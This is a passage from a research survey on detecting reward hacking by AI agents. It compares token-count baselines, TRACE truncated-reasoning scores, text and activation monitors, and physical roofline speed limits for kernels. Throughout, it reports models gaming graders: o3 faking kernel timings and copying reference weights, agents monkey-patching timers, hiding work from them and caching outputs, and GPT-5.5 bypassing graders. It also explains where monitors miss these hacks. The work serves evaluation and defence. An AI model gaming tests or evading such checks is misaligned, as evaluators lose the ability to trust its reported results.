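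The median gives some protection when hacks are fairly uncommon and use far fewer tokens than honest runs. If 30% of baseline runs were hacks using a tenth of the usual tokens, the geometric mean would fall by half, while the median would fall by about 29%, which is still a large error.

A fitted response-time model can hide memorised answers. LaRT estimates the typical length for a question from all the test-takers together, so if many of them had memorised the answer, the question would look easier and seem to need little reasoning. A new test-taker that gave the memorised answer would then have an unsurprising score and length. Exam models with hidden labels for cheats and leaked questions could in principle separate cheats from honest test-takers, but they need many test-takers, including some honest ones.

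Ideally, the baseline would come from before the exposure. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (Chen, Lee and Li, 2020) monitors exam items to detect when their statistics change, for instance because of a leak. It adjusts for changes in the examinees, since the share of correct answers also rises when a stronger group takes the test. Agents need a similar adjustment because a newer agent may be more efficient on every task. Subtracting the residuals on fresh tasks makes this adjustment, as long as the newer agent saves the same proportion on fresh and exposed tasks.

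Baselines can also go out of date without any change in the model's name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one model through the same service two months apart, and its scored responses differed on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness benchmark, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation. Evaluators should therefore rerun some tasks whenever a comparison depends on old runs.

### Data for a first trial

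Researchers could try a simple version of the test on existing records. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,632 hacked runs and 2,352 legitimate ones by three models in 331 task environments. Researchers could compare token use between hacked and legitimate runs of the same task by the same model. But the hacking agents had instructions to look for exploits, so their effort may differ from that of agents that hack unprompted.

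Such a trial can be benchmarked against existing detectors. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model on the text of these runs. With the agent's reasoning included, it caught 83% of hacks at a false positive rate of 5%. A version trained on only the task description, tool calls and terminal output caught 23%.

By comparison, if hacks saved 40% of tokens and the spread was 0.6, a cut-off on each run's residual would catch about 21% of them at the same false positive rate. That is nearly as good as the detector without reasoning, and would require only a token count and a baseline. Whether real hacks save that much is still unknown.

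## Measuring effort by cutting the reasoning short

A token count cannot reveal that a model took a shortcut if the model pads its reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how much of its reasoning a model needs before its answer passes. They designed their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC means area under the curve), to detect implicit reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole but its written reasoning looks like ordinary work.

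### How TRACE calculates a score

The evaluator takes a complete response and keeps only the first part of its reasoning, say 10%. They add text that ends the reasoning and asks for the final answer, then have the model answer several times. The grader marks each answer, and the share that passes estimates the expected reward at that cut. Repeating this at later cuts gives a curve, and the area under it is the TRACE score.

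One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about how many carrots a horse can earn by moving around a chessboard. The answer is 0, which the researchers had planted in the prompt as the question's number. When forced to answer after a tenth of the reasoning, an honest model gave answers including 31, 64 and 32, while a model that had learned to copy the question number answered 0 every time. In its full reasoning, the copying model calculated a gain of 2 carrots and then changed its answer to 0.

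The table below shows two invented responses, with five cuts and five forced answers at each.

| Reasoning kept | Honest response: answers that pass | Hacked response: answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 40% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 60% | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 80% | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Score | 0.36 | 0.96 |

Because the cuts are equally spaced, the average of the five pass rates reasonably approximates the area. If the honest response's true pass rates were those in the table, sampling noise would give its score a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is small compared with the gap of 0.60.

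The evaluator has to mark the forced answers with the grader that the model may be exploiting, even if that grader is wrong. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues altered a mathematics grader so that it rewarded negative answers. One question asked for the coefficient of x³ in (x² + 2x − 1)⁵, which is 40. The model reached 72 in its reasoning but then answered −80. Its forced answers at earlier cuts included −10, −8 and −40. All of these are wrong, so marking them against the true answer would have given zero at each of these cuts. The flawed grader accepted them, which produced a high score.

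### Why the length of the reasoning is not enough

Wang and colleagues reject the much simpler method of measuring the reasoning's length, because a hacking model can write a long justification for an answer it already has. MCML's *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), an account from a research institute involved in the work, compares this to a student working backwards from a known answer. Both responses in the table could be 1,000 tokens long, even though the hacked one was already close to passing after 200.

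Wang and colleagues found that length also failed in practice to separate hacking models from honest ones during training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) later compared the numbers of characters, words and sentences in hacked and honest responses to similar tasks, and found no clear pattern either.

This weakens the case for flagging short reasoning, and LaRT, which uses reasoning length in place of time, would have the same problem. Counts that include an agent's commands and code are less affected, because a shortcut can reduce those too. These experiments used single responses to questions, where a model can only save effort by reasoning less.

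### Planted loopholes and counterfactual labels

To test TRACE, Wang and colleagues needed models that hacked and a way to tell which responses were hacks. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on tasks with planted loopholes. Some loopholes were in the prompt, where mathematics tasks gave the answer as the question number and programming tasks included a correct solution with an instruction not to use it. Other loopholes were in the grader, like the one that rewarded negative numbers.

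They labelled the responses with a counterfactual test, which changes the hint and checks whether the model still succeeds. If the model is right when the hint is right and wrong when the hint is wrong, the original response is labelled a hack. If it is right both times, the response is labelled honest. For a flawed grader, the equivalent is to close the loophole and mark the answer again.

The counterfactual test can mislabel honest work. A misleading hint may distract a model that would otherwise have solved the problem, and some models succeed only part of the time. Suppose a model honestly solves a problem in 70% of attempts. If the test repeats the problem once with a wrong hint, it will label 30% of the model's correct answers as hacks, even if the hint has no effect. Repeating the problem several times would reduce this error.

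### Results against text monitors

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with text monitors, which are language models that read the reasoning and judge whether it looks like hacking. The monitor had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code. The table shows how well each method separated the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's hacked responses from its honest ones. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into a number between 0 and 1 and is high only when both are high.

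| Loophole in the training data | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hint in every question | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Code, hint in every question | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |
| Mathematics, hint in about a quarter of questions | Above 0.8 | Lower than TRACE |
| Mathematics, flawed grader for half of questions | Above 0.8 | Lower than TRACE |

On code, the text monitor missed nearly all the hacks because the model wrote plausible explanations for the solutions it had copied. TRACE did much better, but its F1 score of 0.6 is still low. If half the responses were hacks, a detector that flagged every response would score 0.67, with 50% precision and a 100% detection rate. TRACE may have struggled because honest responses to programming tasks can pass many tests early. Average pass rates in the code experiments ranged only from about 0.7 to 1.0 across all the cuts.

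The mathematics result may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. When every training question had a hint, the honest group in the test included correct responses to questions without one. A model forced to answer those questions early had no hint to copy. Some of the near-perfect separation could therefore come from whether the prompt contained a hint rather than whether the model relied on it.

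In a 2026 follow-up, Wang, Pham and colleagues tested TRACE at the stage of training when honest and hacked responses were both common, and found lower scores. TRACE scored about 0.6 on code and on multiple-choice logic questions, and at most 0.53 in the early stages of mathematics training. Their own method scored about 0.8 on code and logic. For each response, it computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely, and compresses the result into a short list of numbers. It then sorts the responses into two groups by these numbers. Unlike TRACE, it also relies on a strong language model, which inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the hacked responses.

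They also used both methods to select honest responses for further training. In mathematics, 71% of the responses that TRACE selected passed the counterfactual test, compared with 88% for their method. On code, the model trained on TRACE's selection solved 15.4% of problems without relying on a hint, about the same as one trained on a random selection (15.9%). Together, these results suggest that TRACE works well once a model hacks habitually but is much less dependable while the habit is forming. An evaluator testing an agent that hacks only occasionally may have the same difficulty.

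Text monitors have also improved since these comparisons. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced a set of 517 coding runs, also called TRACE. GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the hacks when it could compare several runs, and 45% when it judged each run alone. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the test material differs, but a stronger monitor could well narrow the gap.

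Text monitors catch more hacks when the hack requires reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models on hints that required calculation, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12. The 72-billion-parameter monitor caught 65% of hacks when the hint stated the answer and 96% when it needed three steps of calculation, because the trained model had to write those steps down. Such hacks would probably be harder to detect with TRACE, since the model needs some of its reasoning before it has the answer. Using both methods could cover more cases than either alone.

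### Finding loopholes nobody knew about

TRACE scores can also help an evaluator who suspects a loophole but doesn't know what it is. Wang and colleagues showed this with the mathematics data in which about a quarter of questions had hints. Once the model had learned to use the hints, its hacked and honest responses formed two separate groups by TRACE score. The researchers found the groups with a clustering algorithm, gave a language model examples from each, and asked what exploitable pattern distinguished them. The language model correctly identified the question numbers as the pattern. When the researchers grouped the responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead, it named standard types of mathematics problem and missed the loophole.

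This was one planted loophole, visible at the start of each prompt, and the researchers expect real ones to be subtler. An explanation found this way is also only a hypothesis. If the high-scoring group happened to contain the easier questions, a language model might pick out a harmless feature they share. The evaluator could check by removing the suspected loophole and seeing whether the model being evaluated still passes.

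### Where the threshold comes from

Wang and colleagues flag scores above the model's own score from before training as suspicious. This worked in their experiments because scores rose when models began to hack, while honest models' scores stayed flat under one training algorithm and fell under another.

The threshold becomes less sensitive if the starting model already hacks. Suppose its honest responses average 0.40, but 30% of its responses copy hints and score 0.95. Its overall average would be 0.57, so a later hack scoring 0.50 would go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of questions believed to have no loopholes, or using a percentile of the scores. For example, a threshold at the 95th percentile of honest responses' scores would give a false positive rate of about 5% on similar questions.

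Outside evaluators usually need one of these alternatives anyway, because they have only the finished model. They also need access to its full reasoning and a way to make it continue from the point where that reasoning is cut off, which commercial model providers may not allow.

Today's models may also recognise and use a hint without any special training, a case that Wang and colleagues did not study exhaustively. This makes a high score harder to interpret, because a model might normally ignore the hint and solve the problem, but copy the hint when forced to answer after one sentence of reasoning. The early answers would then show that a shortcut was available, but not that the model used it in its original response.

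### Tasks that need little reasoning

TRACE assumes that an honest model needs most of its reasoning to reach the answer. If an honest model can answer immediately, the curve is high from the start and the response looks like a hack. Multiple-choice questions make this worse because guessing among four options gives an expected pass rate of 25%. Wang and colleagues noticed that models they trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles relied less on their reasoning, probably because they were guessing among the possible answers.

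In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed how often models can give their final answer early when there is no loophole to exploit. They forced DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to answer multiple-choice questions at different points in their reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, the forced answers often matched the final ones from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers started near chance and improved gradually.

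Boppana and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. For 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the classifier was at least 90% confident at every step of the reasoning. If the answers were correct, TRACE could easily misclassify many of these responses as hacks. Larger models tended to settle on an answer earlier, so a threshold set using a weaker model could produce false alarms on a stronger one.

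The problem occurs in predicting events as well as recalling facts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a forecasting model. On 67% of questions, the answer it gave without any reasoning matched the one it most often gave after reasoning.

An evaluator can reduce false alarms by setting a separate baseline for each question, much as exam models give each item its own time intensity. A score of 0.90 is weak evidence of a hack if honest responses to that question usually score 0.85, but much stronger evidence if they usually score 0.35. Whatever the baseline, TRACE has almost no power to detect a hack on a question that honest models can answer immediately.

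### A version that does not need the grader

*Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts TRACE for situations where the evaluator cannot grade the forced answers. The method compares each forced answer with the model's final answer and records how far into the reasoning at least four out of five match.

They tested this on 50 school-level mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, once with a normal prompt and once with the correct answer added as a hint. The model typically settled on its answer 73% of the way through its reasoning without the hint and 3% of the way through with it. In a random pair of one unhinted and one hinted response, the model settled later in the unhinted one about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. This rises to 93% on the 40 problems that the model got right both times.

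Shen and colleagues treat every hinted response as an example of the shortcut, whether or not the model used the hint. They also leave the hint in the prompt when they force an answer. The test therefore has the same ambiguity as TRACE. It also produces more ties on easy problems, which the model can answer early in both conditions. Without a grader, the method cannot distinguish early confidence in a right answer from early confidence in a wrong one. It would also miss the model that gave a different negative number at each cut, because those answers passed without matching the final one.

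This method takes considerable compute. Shen and colleagues cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and take five answers at each cut, so a 600-token response needs about 100 extra answers. They suggest testing a few early cuts first and adding more only if the result is unclear.

### What a version for agents would need

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of TRACE on agents that use tools over many steps. An agent version would have to cut the run between steps, which means restoring the sandbox to its state at that moment, including files and running programs. The evaluator would need to save a snapshot after every step, or at least after each step where they might want to cut.

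An agent whose run is cut short would still have to submit something the grader can mark, and it may not be able to write a working program in one reply, even if it already knows how to solve the problem. For complex loopholes, Wang and colleagues suggest telling the model to wrap up its reasoning instead of answering at once. An evaluator could similarly allow an agent a few more tool calls before it submits. The allowance should be large enough for the agent to finish work it already understands, but not so large that it could solve the task from scratch or find a new hack, because the score would then no longer describe the original run.

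With ten cuts and five attempts at each, checking one run would take 50 partial runs and 50 gradings. An evaluator might therefore use the method only on runs that already look suspicious because of their token counts or a text monitor's output.

The area under the curve may also be the wrong summary for agents, because they often get crucial information from a single tool call. In Thaman's log-file task, o3 could probably have passed as soon as it read the grader's file. But if an agent works honestly for 50 of 60 steps and then finds the answers, its pass rate might stay at zero until step 50, giving a score of only about 0.17. Such late hacks could be common, since only half of the first hacks in Roth and colleagues' runs came in the first quarter of the run.

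An evaluator would probably learn more by finding the step at which the pass rate jumps and looking at what the agent had just read or changed. A jump after the agent reads a grader file suggests a hack, while a jump after it fixes the bug suggests honest work. A training method in *TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated despite its name, estimates how much each turn of a long run contributed to success. It might help an evaluator choose where to cut, though it was not designed to detect hacking.

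The evaluator would also need records from the grader's side. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged runs using only the task description, the agent's actions and the outcome. It missed 65% of the hacked runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. A log showing what the grader read and whether the agent had altered it would make a sudden jump much easier to interpret.

Another option is to monitor the agent's internal activity while it works, which avoids reruns. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a Qwen3-8B coding agent that had up to three turns per problem. Given a hacked and an honest run on the same problem, the best monitor scored the hacked one higher 99.7% of the time on average, with only 8 milliseconds of extra computation. It also learned from failed shortcuts, which TRACE would tend to miss because they earn no reward.

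However, the monitor needed access to the model's internals and a large set of labelled runs. Most of the hacks came from prompts that encouraged shortcuts, and Jiang and colleagues did not compare their monitor with TRACE.

Internal signals of hacking do not always come early either. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models on examples of reward hacking and tracked how much each model's internal activity resembled that of a model trained to hack as it reasoned. The resemblance was strongest near the beginning in Llama and near the end in Qwen. It doesn't measure whether the model's answer would already pass, so Qwen's late signal doesn't contradict TRACE's results. But it suggests that an evaluator should check when hacking becomes visible in each model before relying on early cuts alone.

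## Checking a result against the fastest speed that is physically possible

Token counts and early answers describe how an agent worked, but when the task is to write a fast program, an evaluator can also compare the program's running time with the least time the hardware would need to do the work. A time below a correct limit cannot be the real time for the work, however capable the agent is, whereas statistical checks flag some honest runs by chance. Most published examples involve kernels, the small programs for graphics processors that o3 faked in METR's tests.

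### How to calculate the limit

A processor needs time to do arithmetic and time to move data to and from memory. At best it does both at once, so the total cannot be shorter than the longer of the two:

minimum time = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

Engineers call this the roofline model and normally use it to find out whether arithmetic or memory limits a kernel's speed. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026) explains that no kernel can exceed either limit.

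Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100, an NVIDIA graphics processor. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. Each number takes 2 bytes, so reading both matrices once and writing the result once moves about 100 million bytes. Each second, the H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion of these operations and move at most 3.35 trillion bytes. The arithmetic therefore takes at least 0.14 milliseconds and the data movement at least 0.03, so the multiplication can't finish in less than 0.14 milliseconds.

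Adding the same two matrices moves just as much data but takes only 17 million operations. Memory then sets the limit, at 0.03 milliseconds.

Real kernels run slower than the physical limit because they never use the hardware perfectly. The Stanford lab suggests that even a time very close to the limit may be worth investigating.

### Where a limit can go wrong

If the limit is too low, some hacks go unnoticed. If it is too high, the check flags honest kernels.

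One source of error is the choice of peak rates. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) gives one graphics card's memory bandwidth as 456 gigabytes per second specified but about 270 measured. The specified rate is safer for detecting cheating, because a better kernel might beat the measured one. But with the specified rate, a fake kernel's reported time could be about 41% shorter than the measured bandwidth allows without crossing the limit.

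The operation count can also overstate the work required. The figure of 137 billion assumes the textbook method, but Strassen's algorithm multiplies matrices with fewer operations. Some tasks need far less work than their code suggests. For example, KernelBench, the Stanford lab's set of kernel-writing problems, once included tasks that reduced to a constant, such as taking the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so their mean depends only on how many there are. A kernel could return that constant without reading the data and finish in far less than the minimum time calculated from the original code. Evaluators might disagree about whether this is cheating, but the measured time would be accurate.

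### SOL-ExecBench

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) presents 235 kernel-writing problems that NVIDIA built around these limits ("SOL" stands for "speed of light"). A tool called SOLAR derives the limit for each problem. It runs the reference program to record the operations and the sizes of the data, then rewrites each operation in a standard notation that shows how much arithmetic and data it involves. If SOLAR has no rule for an operation, a language model writes one, and SOLAR tests it against the original. SOLAR then applies the roofline formula to the whole program, assuming that intermediate results can stay on the chip. For one problem, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, the limit on NVIDIA's B200 processor is 0.06 milliseconds.

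The test conditions have to match those assumed in the calculation. SOL-ExecBench clears the processor's cache before each timed run, because a kernel that finds its inputs there can avoid some of the data movement that the limit assumes. It also locks the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measured clock speeds of about 1,940 MHz for some kernels on a B200. At that speed, a kernel limited by arithmetic could, without cheating, finish in up to 23% less time than a limit calculated for 1,500 MHz.

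SOLAR uses the shapes of the data but not the values, so it misses legitimate shortcuts that depend on repeated or structured values. In SOL-ExecBench, a time below the limit is an "audit signal" that prompts a review of both the limit and the kernel rather than an automatic rejection.

When Lin and colleagues ran agents on the problems, their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

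| Type of hack | How it works | Rejected submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision downgrade | Does the arithmetic in a less precise, faster number format | 259 |
| Monkey patching | Replaces the functions that measure time | 134 |
| Stream injection | Puts work in a queue that the timer does not watch | 100 |
| Cached output | Saves the answer during the correctness check and returns it during timing | 67 |
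| Other | Includes hiding work on background threads and skipping it after the first check | 29 |

Runtime checks and a language model that read the code caught these submissions. Lin and colleagues do not report how many had times below the limit.

### How many hacks a time limit would catch

Precision downgrade, the most common type of hack, could often go undetected by this check. If a full-precision kernel takes three times the physical minimum time, a downgrade that halves its time would still leave it at 1.5 times the minimum, which would look like good engineering.

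Cached outputs are easier to catch when a task involves a lot of arithmetic. In the H100 example, copying a saved result means reading one matrix and writing one, which takes at least 0.02 milliseconds. Even an inefficient copy would probably take well under the 0.14-millisecond minimum for multiplication. The minimum for addition is only 0.03 milliseconds, so the check would catch a copy only if the copy used more than two-thirds of peak memory bandwidth.

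A kernel that hides its work from the timer, or changes the timer, can appear to take almost no time, as o3's did. Checking the measured time against the physical limit would catch this unless the agent hid only part of the work or reported a believable false time. If every rejected submission except the precision downgrades had beaten the limit, this check alone would have caught 330 of the 589 rejected submissions, or 56%. The actual share could differ, because some downgrades may also have beaten the limit and some of the other hacks may not have.

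An evaluator can also use the calculation behind the limit to help review the code. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) checked running times against the limit and also had a language model review the code, using a description of the work each kernel had to do. Without filtering, hacks would have inflated the reported speedups by up to 1.9 times. That figure covers the filtering as a whole, so it doesn't show how much a time limit alone would have caught.

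This check is particularly weak on very small tasks. The quickest kernels in Luo and colleagues' tests took about 0.002 milliseconds, mostly to start up. If the shortest physically possible time for a task is less than that, even a kernel that does nothing will take longer than the minimum, so the check will miss it. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench problems that ran for only microseconds and made them larger so that start-up time would not dominate the results. One went from 0.013 milliseconds to about 7 milliseconds, long enough for a kernel that does nothing to be noticeably fast.

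Some hacks do all the computation but not in the way the task requires. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write kernels and found that smaller ones often copied or called the reference program. On tasks that combined several operations, a stronger model sometimes rewrote only the simple ones and left the compute-heavy one to PyTorch, the standard software library. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes kernels that called the standard operation and then copied its output unchanged. Such programs run at ordinary speeds, so checking against a physical speed limit cannot detect them. The GPT-5 project relied on automatic code analysis and a language model judge.

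Hacks can also pass better correctness tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examined 453 kernels that had passed hidden tests and were faster than a strengthened PyTorch baseline. Two language models reviewed the code, and the audit confirmed six hacks.

A physical limit at least caps how much an undetected hack can gain. If an honest kernel takes three times the minimum possible time, a fake one can appear at most three times as fast without crossing the limit.

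### CANN Bench

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, use a more detailed limit for kernels on Huawei's Ascend processors. These chips have six kinds of unit that can work at the same time, some doing arithmetic and others moving data between levels of memory. For any way of organising the task, the busiest unit sets the minimum time. The limit is the lowest such time across the possible ways of organising it:

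minimum time = min over implementations (max over units (work ÷ peak rate))

Data movement sets the minimum possible runtime in 63% of the benchmark's 1,060 test cases. A minimum based on arithmetic alone would be too low in those cases, and the check would miss some impossibly short runtimes.

Gao and colleagues write that no real implementation can violate the limit. However, their procedure searches only a structured set of implementations, so an agent might find a faster one outside it. Their rules allow for this by sending a kernel that beats the limit to review, where the explanation could be a badly derived limit, an exploit in the timing, or something missing from the model of the chip.

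The score is 0.5 for matching an existing implementation, 1 for reaching the limit, and above 1 for a reported time below the limit. If the existing implementation takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a reported time of 40 scores 1.25. An unreviewed hack could therefore score higher than an honest kernel that reaches the limit.

### Speedups above 1,000 times

A huge speedup over the original code is weaker evidence of reward hacking than a time below a physical limit. Luo and colleagues reported that their agents sometimes claimed speedups above 1,000 times on Fused MoE, a component of the language model DeepSeek-V3. The benchmark reused memory locations for its inputs, so the agent wrote a kernel that recognised them and returned a saved answer. The final version, without this trick, was about 93 times faster than the original.

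On another kernel, the same workflow produced a real speedup of 1,101 times on average and as much as 5,366 times on some inputs. That kernel selects the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens from a text. If the text has no more than 2,048 tokens, the faster version can select them all without calculating any scores, while the original calculates them anyway. A rule that rejected every speedup above 1,000 times would have wrongly rejected this result. A physical limit calculated on the assumption that every token needs a score could do the same.

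Lin and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup and its distance from the physical limit (0.10 on a log scale). A very large speedup can be legitimate if the original kernel was inefficient.

### Keeping the clock out of the agent's reach

Comparing a measured time with the physical limit won't catch a false time that is still physically possible. A submitted kernel often runs in the same program as the timer, so its code may be able to produce such a time by changing the timing functions or leaving work unfinished when the timer stops. The agent can also make its kernel seem faster by slowing down the reference implementation, which *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) guards against.

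SOL-ExecBench checks the timing functions for changes before and after each run and makes hidden work finish before the timer stops. Gao and colleagues require the evaluator to keep control of the whole measurement process.

A clock in a separate process or on another machine gives stronger protection if the submitted code cannot access it. It also records start-up delays, so it cannot accurately time a single 0.14-millisecond multiplication. But 10,000 such multiplications on different inputs must take at least 1.4 seconds on any accurate clock. Suppose the internal timer reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds, or 2 seconds for all 10,000, while the outside clock shows 10 seconds. Both times are physically possible, but the evaluator should find out why they differ. Preparing the inputs might explain some of the gap.

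The evaluator also needs to check the answers from the timed runs. Otherwise, a kernel could do the work correctly during a separate test and skip it during the timed runs.

### The RE-Bench training script

The same reasoning can apply to larger programs. In one RE-Bench task, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The score depends on the running time, and the trained model's weights must closely match those of a reference model. An agent can match the weights without training by copying them from the reference model. METR reported that o3 hacked this task almost every time.

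METR looked for abnormally good scores, and a script that skips the training gets one. Calculating the minimum possible training time could make "abnormally good" more precise. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, if the script updates every parameter. Training a hypothetical one-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or at least 15 seconds on four H100s. A script that finished in 5 seconds could not have done the training, but one that took 40 seconds might just be efficient.

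Ordinary software is harder to analyse this way because it is less clear how much work the program has to do. GSO, a benchmark of speed-up tasks from real codebases, instead compares agents with human experts. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that about 30% of models' solutions on it were hacks, and that 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Some hacks reused stored results, and others deleted features. An expert's speedup is a useful comparison, but an agent may beat it without cheating.

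### Weaker floors for other tasks

Most agent tasks do not ask for fast code, and nobody can calculate the minimum effort they require. Hardware limits how quickly a model can produce tokens, but it does not determine the minimum number of tokens a task needs. For example, fixing a bug might take one changed line, and a capable agent might spot the bug with almost no reasoning.

Some tasks still require a minimum amount of visible work. There seem to be no published tests of these minimums, so the following examples are inferences.

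If an agent submits a 6,000-token program after generating only 500 tokens in the whole run, most of the program came from another source. That source could be the grader's solution, but it could also be a code generator or an existing file that the agent was allowed to adapt.

If the answer depends on a file, the agent or a program it runs normally has to read that file. In Thaman's log-file task, o3 copied the grader's answers without searching the log. An evaluator could check whether anything opened the log, and wouldn't need to know how many calls an honest run usually takes. An honest agent that did all the work in one script would pass this check. Requiring a minimum number of steps is less reliable, because one command can read a hundred files.

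Some tasks also need a minimum amount of tool time, for example to train a model or run a long simulation. The evaluator can estimate this minimum by running the required program on the same hardware, but the agent may have found a faster legitimate method.

Because these floors are usually far below the effort of a typical honest run, many hacks will exceed them. In Thaman's task, an agent that opened the log and then copied the grader's answers would pass the file check.

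## Honest speed and costly cheating

Few agent tasks have a physical limit on how fast they can be completed, so an evaluator usually has to judge a pass that used little time or few resources by comparing it with other runs. The comparison is useful only if hacked passes use less time or fewer resources than honest ones. But some honest agents use far less than others, and some hacks use as much as honest work or more.

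### How much token use differs between models

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times each on 20 very long programming tasks, such as building a C compiler. With the same simple harness, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per run and Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million, 11 times as many. The harness mattered about as much as the model. GPT-5.5 used 4.8 million tokens in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 used 21.9 million in Claude Code.

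These medians don't isolate honest efficiency, because they include failed runs, and no combination passed more than 30% of the time. GPT-5.5 also submitted a deliberate bypass of the grader in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of GPT-5.5's short runs may have been hacks, and others may have ended early. The figures also compare different companies' models, so they don't show how token use changes from one version of a model to the next. Token use may even rise, since the better models in the LaRT study reasoned for longer.

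The same data provide some evidence that agents can succeed honestly with relatively few tokens. In one task, agents had to convert a robotics program to another software library and speed it up. Passing runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens, while failing runs used 9.0 million. These passes were probably honest, because the grader rejected all 132 bypasses that Desai and colleagues identified across the benchmark, though their audit could have missed hacks that left no trace. The passing agents may have used fewer tokens because they chose a good approach early and had less to redo, or the passes may have come mostly from models that use fewer tokens anyway. On another task, the medians were almost equal, at 18.5 million for passes and 19.5 million for failures.

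This is another reason to leave failed runs out of a baseline. If an evaluator compared the robotics passes with the typical failure, using a spread of 0.6 on the log scale, the median pass would have a residual of about −2.3, so a cut-off of −1.96 would flag more than half of the passes.

### Baselines from older models and from the same model

Suppose a new model needs 60% fewer tokens than its predecessors on every task. With Smékal's spread of 0.29, a baseline from the older models would flag about 88% of the new model's honest runs. With a spread of 0.6, it would still flag about a third. Adding tasks wouldn't help, because the error is the same on all of them and averaging would only make the difference look more certain.

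The opposite error is to miss a hack. If a new model normally uses twice as many tokens as the old ones, a hack that saves 40% of its usual tokens will still use 20% more than the old models' baseline.

An evaluator can avoid both errors by comparing the model with itself. For each run, they calculate the residual against the old baseline, then subtract the model's average residual across all tasks. The average works like the speed parameter in the exam models, so after subtracting it, only tasks with an unusual saving stand out.

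The adjustment fails if the model hacks on most tasks, because its average resource use then mostly reflects hacked runs. Suppose each hack cuts resource use by 40%. If the model hacks on a tenth of the tasks, the hacked runs will still appear to use 37% less than expected after the adjustment. If it hacks on nine-tenths, they will appear to use only 5% less, and its few honest runs will appear to use 58% more. If it hacks on every task, the hacked runs will look normal.

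Models can hack nearly every task on some benchmarks. Roth and colleagues gave four 2026 models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, and each model hacked between 78% and 100% of them. On EvilGenie, another reward-hacking benchmark, the same models hacked at most 2% of the time.

An evaluator who suspects widespread hacking needs some tasks that the model cannot easily hack, for example because the solution and grader are on a separate machine. Suppose a new version uses 80% as many tokens as the old one on these sealed tasks, but only 50% as many on the others. If general efficiency explains the first figure, the new version should also use about 80% as many on the others, but it uses 38% fewer than that. Hacking could explain the difference, but so could the new version having seen the other, older tasks during training.

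### Remembered solutions

A model whose training data included a task's solution can reproduce it quickly without opening a forbidden file or tampering with the grader. It has broken no rule, so the evaluator has no reason to treat it as dishonest. But if the task was supposed to test debugging and the model only had to recall the fix, the score doesn't measure what the evaluator intended.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely example. An AI agent created a benchmark, and a language model reviewed it. The reviewer objected to two tasks because they contained textbook bugs in machine-learning code, including a failure to reset gradients between training updates. Explanations of these bugs are common online, and the models that attempted the tasks scored close to full marks. The reviewer concluded that the models had probably memorised the fixes, but the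 high scores could also mean that the bugs were easy to fix.

The agent's effort may be more informative here than the record of its actions, which would show an ordinary fix. The agent could save a lot of effort, as one did when Smékal gave it the finished fix. A model working from memory might save less, because it may test the remembered fix first.

To distinguish memory from skill, an evaluator could change the task so that a remembered answer no longer fits, while keeping the difficulty about the same. If the model then uses far more tokens than before and other models don't, memory is the more likely explanation. The evaluator could replace the task or report its score separately, without counting the run as a hack.

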